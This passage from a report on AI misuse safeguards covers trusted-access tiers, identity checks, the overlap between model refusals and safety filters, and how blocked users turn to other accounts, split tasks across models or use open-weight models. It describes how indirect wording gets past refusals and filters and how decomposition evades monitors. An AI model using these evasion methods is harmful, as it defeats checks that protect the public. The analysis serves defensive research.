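|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and adult individuals | Fewer refusals in defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking reported flaws | Blocks on high-risk or ambiguous requests |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and specialised cyber models | Some blocks, and separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
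| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, including confirming that a flaw is real | Stored data and human review of flags, by default |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | The same |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | The same |
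| OpenAI life sciences programme | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on dual-use biology | Blocks on weaponisation, and close monitoring |
| Anthropic life sciences programme | Life scientists | The advanced biology abilities of Claude Mythos | 30-day data retention, by default |

Approval unlocks less than one might expect from the tier names. By late 2026, Daybreak Blue users got fewer refusals on Astra only if their organisation also had Red approval, and GPT-6.2 Astra required Red approval outright. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place even for users with Specialized Access, and at every tier it forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

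Claude Mythos is the clearest example of access by identity. It is the same model as the public Fable, but customers must pass the vetting described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* to use it. Anthropic first gave Mythos to a small group of partners. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded access in June 2026 to about 200 organisations, with the new ones spread over 15 countries. Since October, individuals who pass the check for Defense Access can also use Mythos.

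Anthropic asks for more evidence as the risk increases. Defense Access requires an identity check, a description of the applicant's security work and, for organisations, a promise to meet certain security standards. The company aims to decide within two days. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must also document its employer's security programme, name its leader, and show certificates, published work or a redacted test report. It must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

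That confirmation is still the applicant's word, and two days isn't long to investigate anyone. So the companies keep watching people after they let them in, much as Feldman and colleagues recommend. Anthropic's approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (September 2026), limits the looser safeguards to the uses the customer described in its application. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw them if the customer does something else. Its default rules require human review of automated flags, and because Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support that, Bedrock customers can join only if they have an exemption from data retention. The exemption is odd in a system based on monitoring, since it lets some of the most trusted customers use the most dangerous capabilities with no stored record.

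Both companies also restrict resale. A security firm can't simply build its verified access into a product and let its customers prompt the model, because the model's developer wouldn't know who was asking. Anthropic accepts applications for products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, and for services in which the firm's own staff run the model.

Biology programmes are less developed. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* considers an institution's biosafety and security controls as well as its intended use. Anthropic built its programme with the US government, and in early September 2026 it still expected to open enrolment for scientists "soon" (*Made with Fable 5.1*). *BioTIER* (July 2026), which introduced a test of how models refuse biology requests, observed that nobody had systematically deployed user verification for AI biosecurity. It recommends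 opening some sensitive material to verified scientists under institutional oversight. For the most restricted category, it recommends that developers remove the material from training data and refuse it to practically everyone, so even supporters of verification don't expect a user's identity to settle every request.

### Forged, borrowed and stolen identities

Anthropic and OpenAI both use an outside firm, Persona, to check documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a process that usually takes under five minutes. The user shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. Persona holds the images on its own systems, which creates privacy risks. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that, for cyber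 access, OpenAI also considers signals such as the condition of the user's device.

A live selfie makes a stolen passport harder to use, because the thief's face has to match the photo. It doesn't stop a real person from passing the check and then handing the account to someone else, for money or under pressure. Criminals already recruit people to open bank accounts for them this way. The check still makes each account harder to get. An attacker who spread 100 queries over 20 unlinked accounts would need to recruit 20 people, each of whom could later identify the attacker to the police.

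Someone who steals a verified account avoids the identity check, so the companies have tightened login requirements. Individuals in OpenAI's programme must have a physical security key, a small device holding a credential that can't be copied to another machine. A thief who has the password can't log in without the device. Biometric Update reported a deadline of September 1, 2026, but OpenAI later gave existing users until October 1.

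Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it won't accept long-lived keys. The key that the attackers used against the French retailer worked for about three weeks, so a seven-day limit would have cut them off at least two weeks sooner. That would have helped, but a week is still enough time for groups that can empty a company's databases in an afternoon.

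OpenAI also found a technical fault in its own verification process, removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individuals and apologised. They had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of getting their access back. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse, and that it uses them alongside its other safeguards.

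### People without the right papers

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets individuals apply for its more permissive cyber tiers, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. This restriction is serious because independent researchers find many of the flaws that companies later fix. Anthropic does let small testing firms apply for Red Team Access, and a firm can qualify with a single proof, such as a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A firm without such proof needs at least two testers with offensive security certificates, a year-old business registration and evidence of recent work, so somebody who works alone can't qualify this way.

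Feldman and colleagues would let institutions sponsor independent researchers and visiting scholars, and take responsibility for them. They add that an institution's refusal to sponsor someone is itself a sign of risk. That seems too quick. Any misuse would damage the sponsor's own access, so a cautious university might turn away every stranger, however little risk the applicant posed. Their better argument is that a person with no laboratory can't do much with a new protein design. It applies well to design tools but less well to chatbots, since a doctor in a small practice may need only an explanation from one.

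Location can exclude people too. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic accepts identity documents from most countries but not all. A hospital in an excluded country may face the same criminals as one in Ohio but get less help from the model.

A qualified person may still be refused without learning why. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user who claimed to be a security researcher at a large company reported being rejected despite passing the Persona check. The user said Anthropic's programme had accepted them at once. This is one unverified complaint, but it illustrates how two companies can reach opposite conclusions about the same applicant.

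These decisions affect competition as well as safety. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. OpenAI's criteria include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity "ecosystem", which is a judgment about usefulness and probably favours large firms. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, though a rejected applicant may try again after seven days. Feldman and colleagues want a shared exclusion list, which would make bans more effective but would also spread one company's mistake to all the others. Their proposal leaves the appeals process to each host.

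The companies can fairly answer that a rejected applicant keeps the ordinary model, with the same access as any unverified user. Without verification, they would have to loosen the safeguards for everyone or for nobody. Rejection is still unfair relative to those who were approved, which matters to a small security firm whose larger competitor already has approval.

### Laws and proposals

Public rules could take some of these decisions away from the companies, but few exist. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) listed the lack of binding verification rules for access to AI models, or for buying synthetic DNA, as a regulatory gap. According to the same paper, the European Union's duties for the riskiest general-purpose models cover evaluation, adversarial testing and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York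 and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The proposals apply at different points. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have cloud companies verify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, record what they plan to do with it, and refuse unverified customers above a set limit. That would identify people training a powerful model, but not someone who types questions into an existing one. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for mandatory screening and customer verification by companies that make DNA to order. That would catch an attacker only when they needed to turn a design into a physical sample.

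Feldman and colleagues would extend verification to the design tools themselves. US agencies could require verification as a condition of research grants, probably without new legislation, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology could write voluntary standards. For the riskiest models, they suggest that the federal government might vet individual researchers. They cite as a precedent the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories in the program register with the government and appoint a responsible official. The Justice Department assesses the risk posed by each person, and the laboratory then decides who may handle the material.

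## Do the model and the filters miss the same requests?

Identity checks mostly apply to the few users who ask for extra capabilities. For everyone else, developers rely on both trained refusals and filters. Engineers call this layering defence in depth, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI safety needs it because no single technique is reliable enough. The second layer adds less protection the more it fails on the same requests as the first.

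Suppose people send 1,000 dangerous requests, of which the model wrongly answers 100 and the filter misses 100 (invented numbers). If the misses are unrelated, the filter misses 10% of the requests that the model answers, so 10 get through, or 1% of the total. If the model and the filter fail on the same 100 requests, all 100 get through and the filter adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that also covers the cases in between:

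*P* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. If both rates are 10% and the correlation is 0.5, then 5.5% of dangerous requests get through.

Real safeguards can make overlapping errors or nearly independent ones. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on the actions of AI agents. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When an AI judge was paired with a set of fixed rules, 1.3% got past both, about what would be expected from independent errors.

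### Counting only the requests the model answers

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (September 2026), by Sripad Karne of Columbia University, examines the overlap between the requests a model refuses and those the filters around it catch. It uses 647 harmful requests from three public test sets, on subjects from weapons to fraud and hate speech. Each request has an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, which differ only in how openly they state the aim. Claude models wrote the missing versions, and two AI judges checked that the intent hadn't changed. Two people reviewed a sample of 100 and found the intent unchanged in 97% and 100% of cases. They had trouble telling direct from blunt versions, so the most reliable comparison is between the indirect version and the other two.

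Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests in blunt form, 71 in direct form and 340 in indirect form. It refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer version. For 297 of these, two automated graders both found at least one answer harmful when they compared it with the original request, so Gemma wasn't just answering a milder question.

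Karne then tested seven filters on the same requests. Four were text classifiers, two were probes, and the last was Latent Guard, which compares the model's activations on a request with its activations on known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each filter to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts.

| Filter | Blunt requests caught | Indirect requests caught, where Gemma refused | Indirect requests caught, where Gemma answered | Missed, of the 344 |
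|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 99% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Developers usually measure recall on every harmful request in a test set. Karne also measures it on only the requests that the model answers, because blocking a request that the model would refuse anyway prevents no harm. For example, Llama Guard 3 caught about 609 of the 647 blunt requests, but Gemma had already refused about 603 of those 609. The filter stopped only six that Gemma would have answered.

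Another common measure is the chance that a filter rates a random harmful request as more dangerous than a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 91% on this measure for indirect requests but caught only 21% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. A request can score higher than 90% of harmless ones and still fall below the threshold, which only the top 1% of harmless requests reach.

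Developers' own figures can also leave out how often the model and the filters miss the same requests. When OpenAI estimated how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would break its content policies, it assessed the model's outputs without accounting for its other safeguards. This is a sensible way to judge refusal training, but multiplying the result by a filter's separately measured miss rate to estimate how often both fail assumes that they fail independently.

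The overlap was much weaker for some filters than for others. On indirect requests, gpt-oss-safeguard did nearly as well on those Gemma answered as on those Gemma refused. On direct requests, it caught 78% of those Gemma refused but only 39% of those Gemma answered.

### Adding more filters

A second filter might catch what the model and the first filter both miss. Karne tried all 21 pairs of filters, counting a request as caught if either filter flagged it. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153.

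Two filters also raise more false alarms than one, and this pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 when its threshold was loosened to flag the same 1.8%. Karne had to make both filters in a pair stricter to hold the total at 1%, and the best pair then missed 163. All seven filters together missed 184 at that limit, more than the best single filter. Averaging two filters' scores beat the best single filter for only one pair, which missed 133. Small differences here may not mean much, because between 17% and 25% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts changed from run to run. Karne therefore took the majority verdict of three runs.

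Stacking did poorly mainly because of the limit on false alarms. To meet it, each filter had to flag fewer requests, and so missed a large share of the 344 requests by itself. Karne concludes that the filters share a blind spot, but at the 1% limit the best pair missed 163 requests, not far above the 149 it would have missed if the two filters' misses had been independent. No pair missed over 13% more than independence predicts.

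Whether two filters miss the same requests also seems to depend on their type. With each filter at its own 1% threshold, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard would both have missed about 79 requests if their errors were independent (177 × 153 / 344), but they both missed 108. For gpt-oss-safeguard and the attention probe, the expected number was 115 and the actual number was 116. So a probe can add as much to a text classifier as an independent layer would, if the operator can accept the extra false alarms.

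Those false alarms are acceptable in the first stage of a cascade, where a second classifier checks the flagged prompts. WildGuard's misses fell from 177 to 39 when Karne let it flag 10% of ordinary prompts. But the second classifier would still have to recognise indirect requests as harmful.

### Blunt wording as a sign of harm

Karne's explanation is that the model and the filters have both learned to treat blunt wording as evidence of harm. Karne found a direction in Gemma's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and measured each request's position along it. For the 344 requests, the softer version that Gemma answered scored on average 3.8 standard deviations lower than the blunt version. In Qwen3Guard, the drop for the same requests was 2.1 standard deviations.

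Karne also calculated the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations for blunt and indirect requests, then added it to the filter's activations while it read indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The share that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%, although the text was unchanged. A random change of the same size had no effect, but using the average difference between blunt and indirect harmless requests raised the share to 96%. The filter therefore seems to respond to bluntness even when it has nothing to do with harm. Karne tried this on only one filter and regards the result as consistent with the explanation, not as proof.

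Some of the overlap may arise simply because some harmful answers are easier to obtain than others, whatever the safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked an older open-weight model behind seven safeguards, one of which blocked nearly everything. Accounting for how easily the unprotected model gave each answer removed 71% of the correlation between the other six safeguards' failures. Karne's comparison avoids this problem because it uses three wordings of one request, but the comparison between answered and refused requests doesn't, because those are different requests.

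Wording can also mislead a filter that checks the model's answers. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal phrasing in a harmful answer can lead Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard to rate it harmless.

If filters learned this tendency from their training data, different data might remove it. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma had answered the indirect form of 105 of those 197. Every version used a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts.

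| Training added | Answered requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests, three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

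Training on harmful requests in all three wordings closed the gap, but it also made the filter more likely to flag indirect wording in general. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings removed most of that problem. The last version still flagged harmless requests with alarming words twelve times as often as the original filter did. Karne measured this on 250 everyday prompts, and the filter could wrongly flag a larger share of requests from people who write about pathogens all day.

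Karne tried a common remedy for false alarms, adding 1,350 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data of the version trained on the original wordings. Its recall on answered requests fell to 4%. Most of the added prompts were indirect, so the filter learned to treat indirect wording as safe. Developers therefore need to include each style of wording in both the harmful and the harmless examples. The last version in the table did improve on unseen test sets, where its average recall rose from 44% to 52%.

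### Evidence that the layers complement each other

Anthropic's research from January 2026 is more favourable to stacking. Cunningham and colleagues set every system, single or combined, to refuse 0.1% of harmless chats, so the improvement they found from combining a probe with a text classifier didn't come from allowing more false alarms. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a harmful answer and the classifier didn't flag it, as Karne does when counting misses among the 344. They chose the weight of each score to work best on the test data itself, which favours the combination, but equal weights performed almost as well.

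The most important difference between the filters is probably that Karne's checked only the request, whereas Anthropic's also checked the answer. An indirectly worded question can still lead to a detailed protocol, and a filter that checks the answer can detect that protocol without having to infer what the question meant. Most of the answers to Karne's 344 requests were harmful, so a filter that checked them would have had plenty to detect.

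Karne's probes were also simpler than Anthropic's. The linear probe read only the last token of a request, and *Before the Last Token* reports that such probes catch plain harmful prompts but miss many disguised ones, partly because signs of harm appear earlier in the text. But reading more of the request didn't help in Karne's study, where a linear probe that averaged over the whole request missed 316 of the 344. Karne trained the probes on just 3,000 general prompts, and better training data might matter more than which tokens a probe reads.

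Other comparisons suggest that probes and text classifiers have different strengths. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a probe caught 31 percentage points more jailbreaks than Llama Guard at a similar false-positive rate, but it caught 65% of plainly harmful requests, compared with Llama Guard's 97%. If Karne is right, Llama Guard's lead matters less than it appears to, because models already refuse most plainly harmful requests. Kramár and colleagues also found that no single method was best on every kind of cybersecurity input.

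It is also unclear how far Karne's findings apply to dangerous-capability requests. Only 37 of the 647 requests concerned cybersecurity, and on those the filters' recall differed less between refused and answered requests than in most other categories. Karne dropped another 29 requests, mostly biological, because Claude refused to rewrite them. Karne repeated the main tests on a second open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, and the best text classifier missed 195 of the 470 requests that this model answered only in softer form. But Karne tested no production system, used only single-message conversations in English, and ran Gemma with its reasoning switched off.

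Unlike Karne's filters, production filters for biology and cybersecurity sort requests partly by subject. The filter Anthropic launched with Fable 5 caught almost every biology question. Softening a question about a virus doesn't change its subject, so rewording alone should not easily get it past a filter like that. A narrower filter has to separate dangerous biology questions from harmless ones, and wording could again cause errors. Anthropic's August update, which narrowed the filter, may therefore have made Karne's result more relevant to Fable 5.

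### A test on deployed systems

GPT-5.6's safeguard system combines refusal training, activation classifiers and real-time scanning, and OpenAI describes it as "more than the sum of its parts". Checking that claim requires results for each layer on the same requests. SecureBio notes that the best systems on its biology test combine trained refusals with filters, but an overall refusal rate doesn't show how much each layer contributed.

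A developer, or an outside evaluator with access to the model without its filters, could test whether the model and the filters miss the same requests. Experts would write several hundred requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each in several wordings with the same intent. The developer would run each version several times with the filters off, and the experts would grade the answers. The developer would then run its production filters on the same requests and answers, at the thresholds it uses for customers. To check the false-alarm rate at those thresholds, it could run the filters silently on real traffic, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

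The main test would be to compare the filters' recall (the share of dangerous requests they catch) on requests the model answered with their recall on requests it refused. If the two were about equal, the model and the filters would be failing independently. But if, to use invented figures, the model answered 100 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the filters caught 90% of the 1,000 but only 60% of those 100, then 40 would get through. The overall recall would suggest only 10.

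The developer would also need to have people attack the complete system, because layers can affect one another. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards one at a time and predicted from the combined results that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless prompts. It refused 83%, and more attacks succeeded than expected from the separate tests. The developer could publish all these rates without releasing any of the requests or answers.

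## Do blocked users simply go elsewhere?

A developer protects only its own platform, even if its model and filters rarely fail at the same time. Someone it blocks can open another account, split the task among several conversations or models, or download an open-weight model and run it privately. Each of these workarounds evades different safeguards, and some people lack the skill or patience for any of them. If they were all easy for everyone, blocking would mostly inconvenience honest users.

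### New accounts

The best-documented case of mass account switching concerns the alleged copying of an AI model, not weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says they wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says such companies use resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

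The accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each. Greenblatt assumed that an amateur bioterrorist would need at least hundreds of queries, so one such account might last long enough for a weapons project if nothing in it raised an alarm.

Bans didn't stop these campaigns, but Anthropic linked accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and traced some of them to individual researchers. It also found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. However, the campaigns were easier to detect partly because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times. A few hundred questions about a pathogen would be much harder to spot, particularly through a reseller that mixes many customers' requests.

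Blocked users can get around bans, and logs that track one account at a time, by opening new accounts. This doesn't help them get past refusal training or filters, which can respond to a dangerous question the same way whoever sends it. Identity checks make new accounts harder to open, although people can still borrow or forge identities.

### One task, several models

A person can also get help with a harmful task without sending any request that a provider would want to refuse. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker open-weight model that mostly doesn't. The strong model did the difficult but harmless part of the task, and the weak model did the easy part that made the result harmful.

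In one of their tests, models had to write 300 pieces of code, each with a deliberate security flaw. Alone, Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the test, produced none of them, and Meta's Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3% of the time. Together they succeeded 43% of the time, the largest gain of any pair. Mistral 7B went from 24% alone to 50% with Opus. Giving both parts of the task to the same model barely helped, so the gain came from combining two models. Another AI model graded the code, which makes the exact figures uncertain, but a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for grading errors to explain. Better refusal training wouldn't have prevented this gain, because Opus wrote only ordinary code.

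Refusals have improved since then, but splitting a request into harmless-looking parts still works. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) used 50 biology questions, selected from 4,800 generated candidates, that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly when asked directly, and the best of four ordinary jailbreaks raised that to 19%. When a weak model split the questions and combined GPT-5's answers, the score rose to 51%. For models that refused less often, ordinary jailbreaks did about as well as splitting, so splitting seems to matter more as refusals get stronger. The questions were multiple-choice, so these scores don't show whether someone could make anything in a laboratory.

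Partial refusals may not help much either. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions and had AI judges compare how useful eight models' answers were once recombined. GPT-5.2 partially refused 19% of the questions, more than any other model, yet its answers still compared well with theirs. DeepSeek's model refused 11% outright and was less useful to the attacker. This is a problem for safe-completions, because a general answer may be harmless by itself and still supply information the attacker needs.

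### Tracking the pieces

Filters that check one prompt at a time have trouble with tasks split across several prompts. In the 2025 study, Llama Guard 3 rated part of a dangerous question as more suspicious than part of a permitted one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training it on examples of split questions raised this to 76%.

Brown and colleagues then tried judging users instead of prompts. Their system stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, and a larger model read them together. That model rated a harmful user above a harmless one 86% of the time, compared with 71% when it judged single prompts. Storing the most suspicious prompts worked better than storing the most recent ones, because a run of harmless questions soon pushes suspicious ones out of a short history. Harmless questions mixed in with the others could still raise the false-positive rate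 considerably. The system also needs to know which prompts come from the same person.

A later monitor doesn't need that information. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, grouped similar conversations from different accounts. A cheap check scores each conversation, and once a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads its most suspicious members together. The researchers tested this on hacking exercises that an AI agent had split among many accounts, hidden in ordinary traffic:

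| Harmless conversations per harmful one | What the monitor reads | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Related conversations across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Related conversations across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. When testers attacked it for two months, it caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because people who switched accounts kept reusing variations of the same attack.

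But a real provider has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack, and the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The 1.5% of harmless conversations blocked is also about 30 times the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's final filter would have refused, although the two figures count different things. It would make more sense to use a monitor like this to choose what human reviewers read than to block people automatically. The researchers say the monitor helps with split attacks but doesn't solve the problem.

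Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if attackers can retry from accounts the provider can't link, no monitor relying only on requests and account data can reliably stop harmful tasks split into smaller requests while rarely blocking honest users.

Splitting a task gets past trained refusals and single-request filters, and logs remain useful only when a provider can connect the pieces. GTG-1002's operators divided their espionage into innocent-looking jobs, which Anthropic connected by combining evidence from separate sessions. This would have been much harder if the operators had used a different company's model for each job.

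### Models without a platform

A user who runs an open-weight model privately avoids filters, logs, identity checks and bans, and can also remove the model's trained refusals. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal, reported on a pilot test that found almost no guardrails on open-weight models with their refusals removed. The remaining protection comes from whatever the developer kept out of the training data and from obstacles outside the model.

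Blocked users who switch to an open-weight model lose some capability. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AISI, estimated that the leading open-weight models AISI tested trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

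That estimate leaves out a large jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in two closed models in April 2026. Later in July, the institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model whose weights were due out that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that the model reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 browser flaws, the best models were able to run their own code on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

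These results suggest that blocking a cyber request on Fable or Astra adds little if an open-weight model gives equally good help, but can still keep attackers from abilities that open-weight models lack, such as reliably turning a browser flaw into full control. Developers could loosen older restrictions as open-weight models catch up and keep the strictest ones for new abilities.

The evidence for biology is thinner, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other subjects. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The gap looks smaller than in hacking, but it comes from one test more than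 a year ago, and percentage points can't be converted into months. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models have trailed by about four months in general ability since January 2026, which may be the best available guess for biology.

The fraudulent accounts may have helped close these gaps. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish open-weight models, and Anthropic argues that distillation can spread Claude's abilities without its safeguards. It says such companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. However, Anthropic competes with these companies and doesn't measure how much they gained from Claude. If Anthropic is right, account bans and tracing also help slow the spread of models that people can run without a platform.

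### What a delay is worth

Blocking someone for a few months can still be worthwhile, depending on who that person is. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models what happens when a developer withholds a dual-use model and different groups look for a substitute. The paper is about whether to release open weights, but the reasoning also applies to blocked requests. If a group finds substitutes at a constant yearly rate λ, the share still without one after *t* years is:

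share = *e*^(−λ*t*)

Commey's baseline uses a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, and 0.70 for defenders. It assumes that opportunists, who misuse whatever is easily available, have almost no other route, and the table gives them an invented rate of 0.1.

| Group | Average wait | Still without a substitute after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
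|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunists | 10 years | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Under these assumed rates, blocking is still useful even though some attackers go elsewhere, because hardly any opportunists have found a substitute after a year, while most sophisticated attackers have. Withholding also delays defenders for longer than the skilled attackers it is meant to stop, which is a good argument for trusted access. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, and found that each was best under some assumptions.

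The opportunists' rate may be too low now that anyone can download a fairly capable model, though downloading and running one still takes some effort, and small obstacles put many people off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removing a model from the main download sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, even though copies remain elsewhere. A refusal probably has a similar effect on someone who asks a chatbot on impulse.

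A delay of a few months helps more in cybersecurity than in biology. Defenders with early access to a closed model can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them with an open-weight model, and the fixes keep working after open-weight models catch up. In biology, a delay still reduces the number of people who could attempt an attack in the meantime, but a few months is rarely enough to develop a new vaccine, let alone stockpile it.

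Driving people away can also deprive investigators of evidence, because a would-be attacker who switches from a hosted model to one run at home no longer leaves a log they could read. This is a reason to let a suspicious user continue under observation. To avoid helping an attacker, though, the provider must give only harmless answers and have somebody ready to act on what they see.

### Blocking the physical step

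Someone who wants to build a biological weapon eventually has to take physical steps, which often include ordering DNA. The companies that make DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the design came from Claude, an altered open-weight model or a textbook. They also affect far fewer people than a chatbot filter, since most people who ask about viruses never order DNA.

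AI may also weaken this check. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, includes evading DNA screening among the abilities it measures. It recommends stronger screening. It also recommends that developers restrict help with evading screening for everyone, but offer help with designing DNA fragments and running laboratory robots through tiered access. DNA screening therefore still depends partly on safeguards in the model, which developers can't add to an open-weight model after release. Screening could also miss a new design that resembles no known pathogen, and someone who already works with dangerous pathogens may not need to order anything.

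A customer blocked by one DNA company can also go to another that doesn't screen carefully, so the White House's call for mandatory screening makes sense. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) calls the most significant policy development of the period it covers.

Chemical weapons have a similar physical step, because an attacker needs materials that governments can control. A hacker with a working exploit, however, needs only an internet connection, and the remaining obstacles are the victim's defenses, such as updated software, secure logins and good backups. Moving the block to the physical world would therefore do almost nothing to prevent cyberattacks.

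### Sharing lists of banned users

If users can move between providers, the providers could tell one another whom they have banned, as Feldman and colleagues propose for biological design tools. The benefit depends mostly on whether the next provider can recognise the person. In the earlier example of a 5% detection rate, an attacker got about 20 answers from one account before a ban. With six providers (an invented number) and no shared list, the attacker would get about 120. If each of the other five providers recognises the attacker half the time and turns them away, the average falls to 70. At 90% recognition, it falls to 30.

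Recognising a banned user should be easiest in trusted-access programmes, whose users have already proved who they are. Without a shared list of bans, someone OpenAI expels from Daybreak for misuse could apply to Anthropic the same day. Both companies use Persona to check documents, so they could probably match a person across the two. A list limited to confirmed, serious misuse would spread fewer mistaken bans than one that included every automated flag.

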